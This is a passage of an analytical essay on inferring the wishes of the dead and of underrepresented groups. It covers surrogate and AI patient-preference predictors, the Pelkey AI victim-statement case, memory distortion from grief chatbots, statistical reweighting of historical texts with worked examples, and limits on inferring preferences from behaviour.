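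The surrogates were right 68% of the time. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* adds that surrogates chosen by patients did no better than those assigned by law, and that earlier conversations about treatment made no significant difference. Its own results suggest that a person's life story is also a poor guide to their choices, so the weaver's biography may not help much in predicting her answer.

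In *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a 2024 review, agreement between surrogates and patients ranged from 33% to 100% across studies, with a median of 71%. A 1994 study in the review found that surrogates were more accurate if they had discussed the patient's preferences. But according to *I Wish I Knew* (2025), such conversations seem only to make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. A confident surrogate may therefore be no more accurate than a hesitant one.

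Even 68% may overstate how well surrogates know the patient. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2013) asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates about treatment for a stroke. For a choice between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates predicted the patient's answer 96% of the time. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so someone who knew nothing about them and always guessed "yes" would have done slightly better. Corrected for chance, the agreement was 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Patients were more divided about joining a clinical trial whose design would change as results came in, and surrogates predicted their answers correctly about 49% of the time.

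Some errors come from surrogates' own preferences. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (2020) found that people believed they should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside. The errors may also reflect different attitudes to risk. A historian who would gladly trade salary for time might likewise wrongly assume that the weaver would too.

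Suppose, as before, that the letter makes reading A 75% likely, and that a stand-in with other evidence gives the right verdict 68% of the time. If the stand-in approves of A, its probability rises to 86%. If the stand-in objects, it falls to 59%, so A is still the likelier reading. A project that always adopts the likelier reading would therefore reject A after an objection only if A had started below 68%. The objection is still a good reason to look for more evidence.

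### Predicting a patient's wishes

Poor accuracy led Wendler and the ethicist Annette Rid to propose a patient preference predictor in 2014. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey many people about imagined illnesses and record characteristics such as age, gender and religion. A statistical model would then estimate what a patient with similar characteristics would want.

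*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (May 2026) restates critics' autonomy objection that treatment should follow from a patient's own values, not from what people of the same age, race or income usually choose. A patient who left a church at thirty might reasonably resent a prediction based on its members' views.

In 2024, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* proposed answering this objection with a language model fine-tuned on material by or about the individual patient, such as emails, social media posts, medical records and interviews. Nobody had finished and tested such a system by April 2026, when Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, some of whom are working on one, replied to the proposal's critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*.

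The best result so far comes from a different kind of predictor. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland and reached an accuracy of up to 70.6%. Earp and colleagues cite this as promising because it matches or beats typical estimates of relatives' accuracy, but those estimates come from different people answering different questions. The result also does not show that a model can infer treatment choices from someone's letters. Models built from long interviews with living people have done better on general surveys, but few patients and none of the weavers have given such interviews.

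Two of the survey predictor's developers had earlier criticised personalised predictors. In *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, Starke and Jox (2024) argued that respecting patients requires an understanding of the reasons behind their preferences, which a language model lacks. They also worried that the model might fall back on opinions common in its original training data.

Earp and colleagues reply that it helps to know whether a grandfather would want treatment in a coma even if nobody knows why. They add that relatives' low accuracy suggests they seldom understand his reasons either. A model can also cite evidence. In their example, it cites an email in which John wrote that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate, as a friend's father was after a stroke. This is a good answer if the email exists and John's family can read it. Without the email, the family would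 have only a plausible explanation that the model might have made up.

Whether equal accuracy is enough depends on how the predictor is used. For a patient with no relatives, a prediction as good as a typical surrogate's could be an improvement. But Biller-Andorno and other critics argue that a system that challenges relatives, or settles disputes between them, should be demonstrably more accurate than they are. An appointed objector would challenge relatives, so their stricter standard would apply to it.

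*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes that most people never write an advance directive, which records the treatment they would want if they could not decide. Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style proposed using a personalised predictor to draft one while the person is well enough to correct it. The person could then object in advance, which avoids much of the problem. Developers could offer the same chance to living people whose writing they expect to use for decades, although it comes too late for the weaver.

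### The Christopher Pelkey case

In November 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, a 37-year-old veteran, during a road-rage confrontation in Chandler, Arizona. A jury found Horcasitas guilty, but the verdicts were set aside because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone. A second jury convicted him of manslaughter.

Michigan Public (2025) reported that ten people spoke in support of Pelkey at the sentencing hearing in 2025. His sister, Stacey Wales, then played a video in which an AI likeness of him delivered a statement she had written. It began with a disclosure that this was "a version of Chris Pelkey recreated through AI". The likeness told Horcasitas that in another life the two men could probably have been friends, and added, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives."

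The judge, Todd Lang, said, "I loved that AI." He called it genuine and said that Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness of Mr. Horcasitas" matched the character he had heard about that day. PetaPixel's *Slain Man's AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025) quotes him telling the family that although they had demanded the maximum sentence, "I didn't hear him [Pelkey] asking for the maximum sentence". Lang then sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years for manslaughter, the longest term available. Prosecutors had asked for nine, by most accounts, and the defence for seven. An endangerment charge brought the total to twelve and a half years, according to KVIA.

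Wales discussed the script at a Harvard panel on 27 October 2026. O'Grady (2026), in *'Digital resurrection' leaves legal, moral questions to the living*, reports that Wales avoided making the likeness forgive Horcasitas because she did not know whether her brother would have. For the same reason, she left out any request for a particular sentence. Lang therefore heard forgiveness that Wales had tried not to express, and treated the missing request as a sign of what Pelkey wanted. His interpretation was natural, since the family's own lawyer had called the video "a message of forgiveness". Wales knew what she had left out, but nobody had the job of correcting the judge on Pelkey's behalf.

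Horcasitas appealed, arguing that the lifelike video had given imagined words undeserved authority. The state replied that the video reflected what Wales believed her brother would have said, that the two had been close, and that the video was consistent with a statement he had written. The state and the family also argued that the video clearly credited Wales, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026).

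On 30 September 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but ordered a new sentencing. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The judges did not object to the real footage of Pelkey in the video, but they wrote that the likeness "erases the interpretive distance" between what the family believed he would have said and his own opinions. The likeness had even called itself "a true representation" of him. The initial disclosure did not help, because "no disclaimer could cure that error". In *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair*, Brown (2026) says the fault was one of attribution, because the video presented a sister's imagined statements as coming directly from her brother.

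The judges admitted that they could not tell exactly how the video had affected the sentence. Strangely, Lang imposed the maximum term after a message he took as forgiving. Perhaps the video made him feel the loss more keenly, as it was meant to. Wales told Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, that she had wanted to sway the judge, and she told the Harvard audience that she had wanted the maximum. She also said she had carefully kept her own anger out of the script. That may also be true, but a grieving sister who wants a long sentence is poorly placed to check it.

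Wales defends Lang, saying that he spoke for about half an hour and mentioned the video only once, although the opinion quotes several references to it. Lang is also due to impose the new sentence. Wales is prepared to read the same script aloud, and told Gault, "Chris's sentiment does not change. The delivery method will." Reading it aloud would remove the court's main objection, because everyone would hear a sister describing what she believes, but it would not make her belief more accurate. The Harvard classicist Kathleen Coleman objected that whoever writes such a script has complete control over it, however sure they feel, and that "nobody is ever completely predictable".

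### Simulations that change the witness

Relatives may be poorly placed to correct a chatbot that imitates someone they knew, because talking to it can change what they remember. Helena Ward, an Oxford philosopher, calls this "mnemonic distortion" in a November 2026 paper, which SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) describes in detail. The chatbot's false statements become part of the user's memory of the dead person and may eventually replace earlier memories.

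Ward traces the risk to the way these chatbots present their answers. One answer may repeat something the dead woman wrote, another may extend her opinions, and a third may be invented, but the chatbot gives them all in the same voice. Ward compares this to reading a biography of an author you know well. You recognise much of it as correct, so you accept the new passages too, even though some are made up. Ward argues that the harm depends on how developers design the chatbots. Marking every invented answer would remove much of the harm, though it might spoil the illusion that users want. Hulick (2026), in *AI 'ghosts' can comfort mourners*, reports on a small study suggesting that emotional fit, more than perfect accuracy, may make such chatbots feel real.

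Yifan Li and Xingyu Lan of Fudan University interviewed 26 people in China who had each talked to a simulation of a dead person for at least a month. Many corrected the simulation's mistakes at first. One woman showed a photograph to a chatbot simulating her grandmother. The chatbot replied that it had been windy that day, and that her granddaughter had refused to wear her scarf and had wrapped it around her grandmother's neck instead. The woman could not remember this and asked the researchers whether she had forgotten it or the chatbot had invented it. Another participant chose to let their father's harsher traits fade from memory.

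The study relied on interviews with volunteers from online mourning communities, so it cannot show how common such distortions are. It also did not compare their memories with a record of what happened. But it suggests how a simulation could prevent the person best placed to object to it from doing so.

Suppose that 75% of a simulation's claims about a grandmother are true, and that her granddaughter would initially object to 80% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones. A claim she lets pass is 93% likely to be true. If her memory blurs until she objects to only 20% of the false claims, that probability falls to 77%. A developer who still counted her silence as approval would be overconfident. To avoid this, relatives should record what they remember before anyone shows them the simulation.

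### Stand-ins for the famous and for groups

The long dead have no relatives left who could notice an invented memory, and a simulation can easily repeat its makers' opinions. In 2025, the White House worked with PragerU, a conservative media organisation, on AI videos of figures from the American Revolution. The simulated John Adams says that "facts do not care about our feelings", a version of a slogan made famous by the commentator Ben Shapiro, who has presented videos for PragerU. The real Adams, defending British soldiers in court in 1770, said that "facts are stubborn things". The resemblance makes the new line sound plausible, but Adams was asking a jury to follow the evidence despite public anger, not arguing about political correctness.

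Models that speak for living groups have related faults. The main evidence comes from *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, by Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson (2025). They compared people's answers with those of four models prompted to speak as members of particular groups. Their studies covered 16 demographic identities and 3,200 participants.

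Wang and colleagues found that models could sound more like outsiders imitating a group than like its members. One reason is that most online text does not identify its author, so a model asked for the view of a blind person draws on what sighted people have written about blindness as well as on what blind people have written. The models' answers also varied less than people's, which the researchers call flattening. Training rewards a model for producing likely text, so uncommon opinions tend to disappear. If 60% of a group favoured reading A and 40% favoured B, a model that always gave the most likely answer would choose A every time.

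Wang and colleagues reduced these problems somewhat, for example by giving the model a name common in the group instead of a group label. The models they tested are now several generations old, and newer ones may give more varied answers. But even the best models of 2026 still exaggerate group traits. In Underwood and colleagues' tests, they portrayed women of the past as implausibly pious.

A stand-in that leaves out the differences within a group is especially bad at objecting on the group's behalf, because the members most likely to dispute an interpretation of the group are often those who differ from its majority. When a group's members are alive, developers should consult several who disagree with each other and use a model only to suggest questions.

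### Terms of a sound appointment

The objector should have no stake in the outcome. Wales knew her brother better than any neutral person could, which is a reason to hear her as a witness but not to let her speak as him. In the weaver's case, her descendants, a textile union and the mill owner's family could likewise give evidence, while someone else decided whether to object. That person should receive a fixed fee in advance, whatever they conclude. A historian who has published a book defending reading A is a poor choice, but few experts on the subject will have no opinion, so it may be easier to find two historians with opposite leanings than a neutral one.

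The objector also needs access to the sources and the project's records. For the weaver's letter, this means the page image as well as the transcription, the rest of the newspaper, the readings the project rejected, and every prompt it gave to a model. The objector should write down an interpretation of the letter before seeing the project's reading or hearing any simulated weaver. Otherwise, the objector may mistake a fluent version of reading A for what the letter plainly states.

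An objection should stop publication until the project answers it. It should not automatically reverse the reading, since an objector no more accurate than a typical surrogate will often be wrong. A separate reviewer could settle the dispute by a fixed date, which would prevent indefinite refusals like those scholars met from the Joyce estate. The project should not be able to dismiss the reviewer or the objector for disagreeing. If acting on the reading could seriously harm someone, the project should wait for the evidence before acting, however long that takes.

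Finally, the objector should have to give reasons. Until 1983, the Catholic Church required an official, the devil's advocate, to argue against each proposed saint, and the candidate's supporters had to answer the arguments. "She would never have accepted lower wages" is a much weaker objection than a citation to the minutes of a meeting where she voted against a pay cut. Other people can read the minutes and may find that the objector has misunderstood them. The objector should also have to give reasons for approving a reading, because an unexplained approval could come from someone who searched the minutes and found nothing against the reading, or from someone who never opened them.

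## Weighting the sources

An objector can dispute how a project reads one letter, but the project must still combine hundreds of readings into an estimate of what a whole population wanted. The people who wrote most will dominate that estimate unless someone corrects for it. The usual correction is to give more weight to texts from groups that left few behind.

### Reweighting a mill town

Suppose that a mill town of 10,000 people left 400 texts about working hours, each by a different author. All the figures are invented.

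| Group | People | Share of the town | Surviving texts | Share of the texts | Texts favouring shorter hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 8,000 | 80% | 20 | 5% | 70% |
| Clerks | 1,500 | 15% | 100 | 25% | 50% |
| Owners | 500 | 5% | 280 | 70% | 20% |

Of the 400 texts, 120 favour shorter hours, so the raw average is 30%. This is mostly the opinion of the owners.

Inverse-probability weighting starts from the inclusion probability, the chance that a person's views were recorded in a surviving source. Twenty of the 8,000 workers left a text, a chance of 1 in 400, so each of the twenty stands for 400 workers. Each clerk's text stands for 15 clerks and each owner's for about 1.8 owners. Among those who favoured shorter hours, the 14 workers stand for 5,600 people, the 50 clerks for 750 and the 56 owners for 100. The weighted estimate is that 6,450 of the 10,000 people, or 64.5%, favoured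 shorter hours.

Post-stratification reaches the same answer by dividing each group's share of the town by its share of the texts:

- workers: 80% / 5% = 16
- clerks: 15% / 25% = 0.6
- owners: 5% / 70% = 0.07

These are the earlier weights divided by 25, which doesn't change an average. The methods differ in what the researcher has to know. Post-stratification requires the size of each group, perhaps from the census of 1841, which recorded occupations but often left out the work of married women. Inverse-probability weighting requires the chance of leaving a trace, which a researcher could also calculate from rates of writing, printing and scanning. The weavers whose chance came to 16 in 10,000 would each get a weight of 625.

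A researcher who also wanted to match the town's mix of sex, age and religion would find combinations with one text or none. Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023), in *balance*, describe two methods for handling this. Raking adjusts the weights to match the totals for one trait, then the next, and repeats the cycle until all the totals match. It does not guarantee the right number of, say, young Catholic women. The other method uses a regression to predict each person's chance of being in the sample from all the traits at once.

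### What the 400 texts are worth

After weighting, one worker's letter counts as much as 224 owners' letters. If a single worker had written the opposite, the estimate for the whole town would move by four percentage points. The effective sample size measures this loss of precision. It is roughly the number of equally weighted texts that would give an equally precise answer, and *Sensitivity of weighted least squares estimators to omitted variables* (2025) gives the formula as

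(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For the mill town this is

400² / (20 × 16² + 100 × 0.6² + 280 × 0.07²) = 160,000 / 5,157 ≈ 31

Pollsters use this number instead of the real sample size to calculate a margin of error, as *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (2026) explains. Here the margin grows from about 5 points to about 18. The formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the answers, but in this town the workers have both the largest weights and the strongest support for shorter hours, so 31 is only a guide.

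The effective sample size is still a useful guide to where to search next. If an archivist found another 1,000 owners' letters, it would stay at 31, but another 80 workers' letters would raise it to about 151.

### What weights cannot repair

Sarig and colleagues set out two assumptions that weighting depends on. Everyone in the population must have had some chance of being included, and within each group, the chance of leaving a text must not depend on the values being measured.

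The first assumption fails if a group left nothing. If all twenty workers' letters had burned, no weight could have replaced them, because the formula would divide by zero. Software that dropped the empty group and rescaled the others would estimate that 42.5% of the town favoured shorter hours, based only on clerks and owners. The researcher should report either a range for the town or an estimate that covers only clerks and owners.

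Weighting makes the whole estimate depend on the second assumption, that twenty people were typical of 8,000, which can be false without any sign in the data. Workers who wanted shorter hours may have been keener to write. If only 45% of the silent workers wanted shorter hours, the true figure for the town was about 44.5%, and the weighted estimate is 20 points too high. If fewer than 48% did, the raw average of 30% happened to be closer to the truth than the weighted one.

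In 1936 the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, posted ballots to ten million people and received about 2.4 million back. It predicted that Alf Landon would easily beat Franklin Roosevelt, who then won in a landslide. Its mailing lists over-represented better-off people, but Sarig and colleagues point to research suggesting that the larger problem was who replied, since people who strongly disliked Roosevelt were more likely to return a ballot. In 2017 Sharon Lohr and Michael Brick reweighted the replies by how people said they had voted in 1932. This would have predicted the right winner but still left a large error in Roosevelt's share of the vote.

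More replies of the same kind would not have helped. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, make the same point about the data developers use to align AI systems, which come from people who chose to take part. Of the errors they list, only random sampling error shrinks as the dataset grows.

### Unreliable witnesses, copies and extreme weights

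A researcher may also want to trust some witnesses more than others. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), which trained software agents on people's live feedback, offers some support for this. With most of the methods it compared, the 15 strongest evaluators produced better agents than all 50. But when everyone voted on each comparison, the full group did as well as the top 15, because the votes diluted individual mistakes. Voting would not remove a mistake that everyone made for the same reason, such as workers' fear of a manager who was listening.

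Reliability weights can also undo the correction for missing groups. If the researcher halves the weight of every worker's letter because cheap newspapers scan badly, the estimate for the town falls from 64.5% to 61%, although no evidence about anyone's opinion has changed. It is safer to adjust for reliability within each group and keep the workers' total weight at 80%. If a witness is biased in a known direction, the researcher should correct for the bias, because reducing a report's weight does not make it less biased.

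How a researcher should count copied opinions depends on who did the copying. Suppose 11 of the 14 workers' letters in favour of shorter hours repeat the wording of one printed circular. Counting those 11 as one letter lowers support among workers to 4 in 10 and the estimate for the town to 40.5%. That is right if editors reprinted one woman's letter in 11 newspapers, because she is one person. But if 11 workers each chose to sign the circular, a researcher estimating how many people wanted shorter hours should count them all. As with opinions copied from one sermon, though, the extra signatures add little evidence for any factual claim in the circular.

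A prolific author, like a reprinted one, can get too much weight. A clerk who left a thousand pages of diary should not outweigh a thousand other clerks, so the researcher should average each author's texts before combining the averages across authors.

Capping the largest weights makes the estimate steadier, but also biases it back towards the groups that wrote the most. *Doubly Robust Estimation with Stabilized Weights for Binary Proximal Outcomes* (2025), a statistical paper on a type of clinical trial, explains that moderate capping can reduce the total error, especially in small samples. The mill town example shows why the capping should be moderate. The typical error below is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the variance, assuming the percentages in the first table are each group's true opinions.

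| Largest weight allowed | Expected estimate | Effective sample size | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (no cap) | 64.5% | 31 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 62.1% | 38 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 57.8% | 60 | 9.0 |
| 1 for every text (no weighting) | 30.0% | 400 | 34.6 |

Capping the weights at 10 helps slightly, but capping them at 5 does harm, even though it nearly doubles the effective sample size. Standard rules may not help in choosing a cap. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) trims weights at the 1st and 99th percentiles, which would change nothing here because 5% of the texts share the top weight. In historical work, the largest weights usually belong to the people least represented in the record, so a project that caps them should also publish the uncapped result.

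### Statistical weight and moral weight

So far, a text's weight has been statistical, meaning how much the text should move an estimate of some fact, such as how many people in the town wanted shorter hours. A person's moral weight is how much their wishes should count when someone decides what to do. A worker's letter has a weight of 16 because most workers left no letter, not because its author mattered more than other people. If the author asked for her papers to stay private, her request counts as one person's and doesn't outweigh the same request from 223 owners.

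*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) draws a similar distinction among the people whose ratings train chatbots. Raters may serve as evidence, in which case what they say matters, or as authorities, in which case their standing as representatives of the public matters. They may also extend the designers' own judgement to new cases. These roles require different treatment. OpenAI, for example, used 75% agreement with its own researchers as a soft cut-off when it chose raters for InstructGPT, its early instruction-following model. Coyne classifies that project as mostly an extension of the researchers' judgement, for which the test makes sense. The same test would defeat the purpose of a panel meant to represent the public, because it would remove people for disagreeing with the researchers.

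Merging the two kinds of weight produces answers that are hard to defend. Suppose a project is advising on shifts at a warehouse and wants to consider both the mill workers and the warehouse's current workers. It has letters from the twenty mill workers, 70% of whom favoured shorter hours, and a survey of 200 living workers, 40% of whom favour them. Pooling all 220 records gives 42.7% in favour. The dead workers have only 9% of the influence because few of their letters exist.

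The project should have estimated each group's view separately, then decided how much say each group deserves. If the living and the dead get equal say, the result is 55%. If the dead get half as much say as the living, it is 50%, and if they get none, it is 40%. People can argue for any of these weightings. The shortage of letters is a reason to be unsure about the 70% estimate, but it doesn't affect how much the mill workers' wishes matter.

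The opposite mistake is to let a moral judgement change an estimate of fact. Suppose a historian wants to know what the mill workers wanted, and has twenty of their letters and twenty family stories told by living descendants. Support for shorter hours appears in 70% of the letters and 40% of the stories, so weighting the two sources equally gives an estimate of 55%. A developer who thinks the wishes of the dead should count half as much as those of the living might halve the weight of the letters, which lowers the estimate to 50%. The new estimate is less reliable because the developer has discounted the better evidence on the grounds that the people who wrote it are dead.

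Coyne adds that raters can have authority only if they are a random or representative selection of the public, and probably only if the designers agree to be bound by them. Neither condition holds for the people who wrote the 400 surviving texts. Reweighting the texts can improve an estimate of the town's opinion, but it does not give the writers authority.

### Eras, and the dead beside the living

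A collection that spans several centuries also needs a weight for each period, and these weights should depend on why the project is consulting the past.

Equal weights suit a project that traces change, because every period matters to the comparison however many people lived in it. But the boundaries between periods are arbitrary, and splitting the nineteenth century into two periods doubles its influence. Weighting by population treats every person alike, which suits a search for values that people have widely shared. But Great Britain had about 10.5 million inhabitants in 1801 and 37 million in 1901, so 1901 would count about three and a half times as much as 1801. Weighting by closeness to the present makes sense for predicting what people want now. If a text's weight halves with every fifty years of age, one from 1845 counts for about 8% as much as one from 2026. Using those weights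 to learn whether the present has lost sight of something would largely settle the answer beforehand.

Equal weights are sometimes more accurate than population weights. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used language models to generate opinions for demographic groups in 131 countries, then compared the combined result with real surveys. On the main set of questions, equal weights did slightly better. With the largest model, the distance from the survey results was 0.276 with equal weights and 0.284 with population weights, where 0 would be a perfect match. Wu and colleagues found that the models' errors were larger for the groups with the largest weights, which helps to explain the result. Their population weights were also approximate, because they multiplied separate figures for traits such as age and religion as if the traits were unrelated. The finding is therefore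 a reason to improve the estimates for large groups, but it does not show that small groups deserve more say.

How much moral weight to give the dead is a separate choice that depends on whether they have claims at all. The case for giving them none is that the living must bear a decision's consequences and can still complain about it. The case for full weight is that a wish doesn't become less important to the person who had it because that person later dies. Uncertainty about what the dead wanted belongs in the estimate of their wishes. People often use it to justify giving the dead less weight, but a project that does both counts the uncertainty twice.

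The dead greatly outnumber the living, so even a small weight for each dead person could give the dead control. A project that wants to give them some say could fix their combined share in advance, for example at 10%. Digitising another archive would then improve the estimate of their wishes without increasing their power.

### What developers do about unrepresentative raters

For years, most developers did little to control who their raters were. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the research and found that almost all of the 50 papers that used feedback to steer large language models relied on crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online for pay. At least 13 relied on their own authors for some of the work.

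Newer projects balance their samples when they recruit. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 chatbots. The researchers collected similar amounts of data from each of 22 demographic groups, then weighted the results to match the census. Age made the most difference. One model ranked second among British people under 35 and tenth among those 55 and over. The study did not balance for education or social class, the traits that would matter most in the mill town.

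Petrova and colleagues also use a statistical model that shares information between groups, which pulls unusual results towards the average. This is sensible when every group has thousands of comparisons, but with twenty workers' letters, it could pull the estimate of the workers' opinions towards those of the clerks and owners. If the workers' estimate fell from 70% to 60%, the estimate for the town would fall to 56.5%.

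Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, start from an existing pool of 1,394 raters that does not match the American public. They weight each rater by the chance of being drawn for a panel that does. In the mill town, a panel of 20 would need 16 workers, three clerks and one owner. Each worker in the pool would have an 80% chance of a seat, each clerk 3% and each owner 0.36%, in the same proportions as the weights of 16, 0.6 and 0.07. Sana and colleagues also use the term "inclusion probability", but for the chance of being chosen from the pool, not of getting into it. A rater's weight therefore rises with that probability, whereas in inverse-probability weighting a text's weight falls as its author's chance of being recorded rises.

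Another language model judged the results against 75 principles that a representative group of Americans had helped to write. The model trained with these weights beat one trained on the unweighted pool 52.0% of the time, a very small gain. A model trained only on one such panel, of 145 people, won 61.8% of the time. Sana and colleagues checked that this was not simply because the panel's model had changed more during training. But they drew only one panel, and just 56 of its members were in the study's US group, so the larger figure may be partly due to luck.

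Some of this carries over to the dead. Sana and colleagues count each rater once, however many comparisons that person made, and the same rule works for diarists. Census weights can also be used where a census exists. Bailey, Cole and Massey (2020), in *Simple strategies for improving inference with linked data*, used records of about 500,000 Americans whom an earlier project had traced between censuses from 1850 to 1930. Some people are easier to trace than others, so Bailey and colleagues estimated each person's chance of being traced and weighted the records to resemble the whole population. The earlier project had supplied its own weights, but tests still found differences about 63% of the time on traits those weights ignored. The censuses also had gaps, since those of 1850 and 1860 listed enslaved people on separate schedules, usually without names. Even a complete census wouldn't record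 what people wanted.

Other methods work badly on an archive. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) infer the possible sizes of groups with different opinions from raters' comparisons, and train a system to reflect those groups in proportion. This protects minorities among the raters, but applied to the 400 texts it would give the owners' opinions roughly the 70% share they have in the archive. Petrova and colleagues could recruit more people over 55, but the nearest equivalent for workers from the 1840s is to search for uncatalogued letters. If a developer instead added 1,000 simulated workers from a historical language model, the formula would give a much larger effective sample, but the estimate would still depend on twenty real workers and whatever the model had learned from other people's writing.

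## Stating the uncertainty and acting on it

The weighted estimate for the mill town, 64.5% in favour of shorter hours, had a margin of error of about 18 points. Letters from another eighty workers would shrink that margin, but they would not help with what economists call identification problems, which remain even with unlimited data of the same kind. Manski (2026) argues in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that these problems are often the main difficulty, and that only better data or further assumptions can reduce them. Anyone interpreting the mill workers faces two such problems. They cannot tell from a worker's behaviour what she wanted as distinct from how well she pursued it, and they cannot learn from the surviving letters what workers who never wrote would have wanted.

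### Opposite goals, identical behaviour

Suppose the weaver left a mill that ran twelve hours a day for one that ran ten and paid less. If she chose sensibly, this suggests that she would trade pay for time (reading A). But a woman who cared only about money and reliably picked whatever was worst for her would have made the same move.

Nobody would take that woman seriously as an explanation, but it is surprisingly hard to justify ruling her out. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as having two parts. The reward function, R, contains her goals. The planner, p, turns goals into behaviour, and includes all her skills, habits and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). Armstrong and Mindermann give their observer every advantage by assuming that he already knows what she would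 do in every possible situation, so watching her for longer would teach him nothing. Their argument then runs as follows:

1. Any goal fits. Whatever the behaviour and whatever the goal, some planner connects them, if only one that ignores the goal and behaves the same way regardless.
2. The opposite goal fits too. Let −p be the planner that does with any goal what p would do with its opposite. If −p has the goal −R, the two reversals cancel, so −p(−R) = p(R). If a sensible weaver who valued her evenings explains the behaviour, so does a perverse one who hated them.
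3. A preference for simple explanations does not help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Two minus signs add almost nothing to it. Some useless explanations are also very short, for example that the weaver wanted nothing and followed a fixed script, or that her only goal was to do exactly what she did.

They also argue that a realistic explanation is probably longer than the useless ones, because it must specify a person's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic explanation would have to include the size of every such effect.

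This last claim is the weakest part of the argument, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer it only as a conjecture. One objection is that a person's real goals and habits might be the shortest way to generate her behaviour, since they did generate it. Another is that similar reasoning would seem to prevent physicists from separating the laws of nature from the universe's starting conditions. Both objections are fair, but neither makes simplicity a good reason to reject the reversed pair, because a difference of a symbol or two is a poor basis for deciding whether the weaver loved or hated her evenings.

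Opposite goals can explain the same act even if we assume that people try to get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, holding a hand that only four tens can beat. She matches his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have guessed from his confidence that he has the tens. Similarly, the weaver may have moved to the ten-hour mill because she wrongly expected to earn more there. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) makes the related point that an AI system's behaviour only partly reveals its beliefs about how the world works.

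### Assumptions that restore an answer

People constantly judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A researcher might assume that the weaver usually pursued her goals with moderate competence, that a complaint meant something had gone badly for her, and that she told her sister the truth when she had no reason to lie. The first assumption is enough to rule out the perverse weaver.

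Stronger assumptions support more detailed conclusions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer watching someone who is still finding out what suits them. If the observer assumes only that the person's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, he can learn which option is best for them, but no method is guaranteed to reveal how much better it is. To learn that, he needs a stronger assumption, such as that the person chooses options with probability proportional to e^(β × reward).

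Suppose the weaver moved back and forth between the two mills and spent 80 of 100 weeks at the ten-hour mill. Under that rule, the gap in value between the mills is ln 4 / β, which is 1.4 if β is 1 and 0.7 if β is 2. A researcher cannot determine β from her work record, so they can say fairly safely that she preferred the shorter day, but need a much stronger assumption to say by how much.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no realistic model of human behaviour can be free of error, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes a small or a large error in the inferred goal. One alternative is to learn people's biases from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) found that this could work better than making a wrong assumption about the biases, but the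 harm from the approximations it required outweighed the benefit.

A living weaver could tell a researcher, "I moved for the money, and I was wrong about the wages." Even her answer would not be final, since people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions. For a dead weaver, the best substitutes are the wages the new mill advertised, a letter in which she regretted the move, or a workmate's description of her as careful with money. Interpreting this evidence requires the same kind of assumptions as interpreting the move itself. Because she can no longer confirm those assumptions and nobody else can do so for her, a project should list them beside its conclusion.

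### Bounds on what the others wanted

Most of the town's workers left no letter at all. Bounds are the lowest and highest answers the evidence allows when nothing is assumed about those who left no trace. Suppose the surviving texts are a fair guide to the clerks, the owners and one worker in ten, perhaps the tenth who wrote easily. The other nine tenths of the workers make up 72% of the town. If none of them wanted shorter hours, support across the town was

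0.08 × 70% + 0.15 × 50% + 0.05 × 20% = 14%

If all of them did, it was 14% + 72% = 86%. The width of the range is the share of people for whom there is no evidence. Another thousand letters from the same tenth of workers would make the 70% more precise, but the range would stay 72 points wide.

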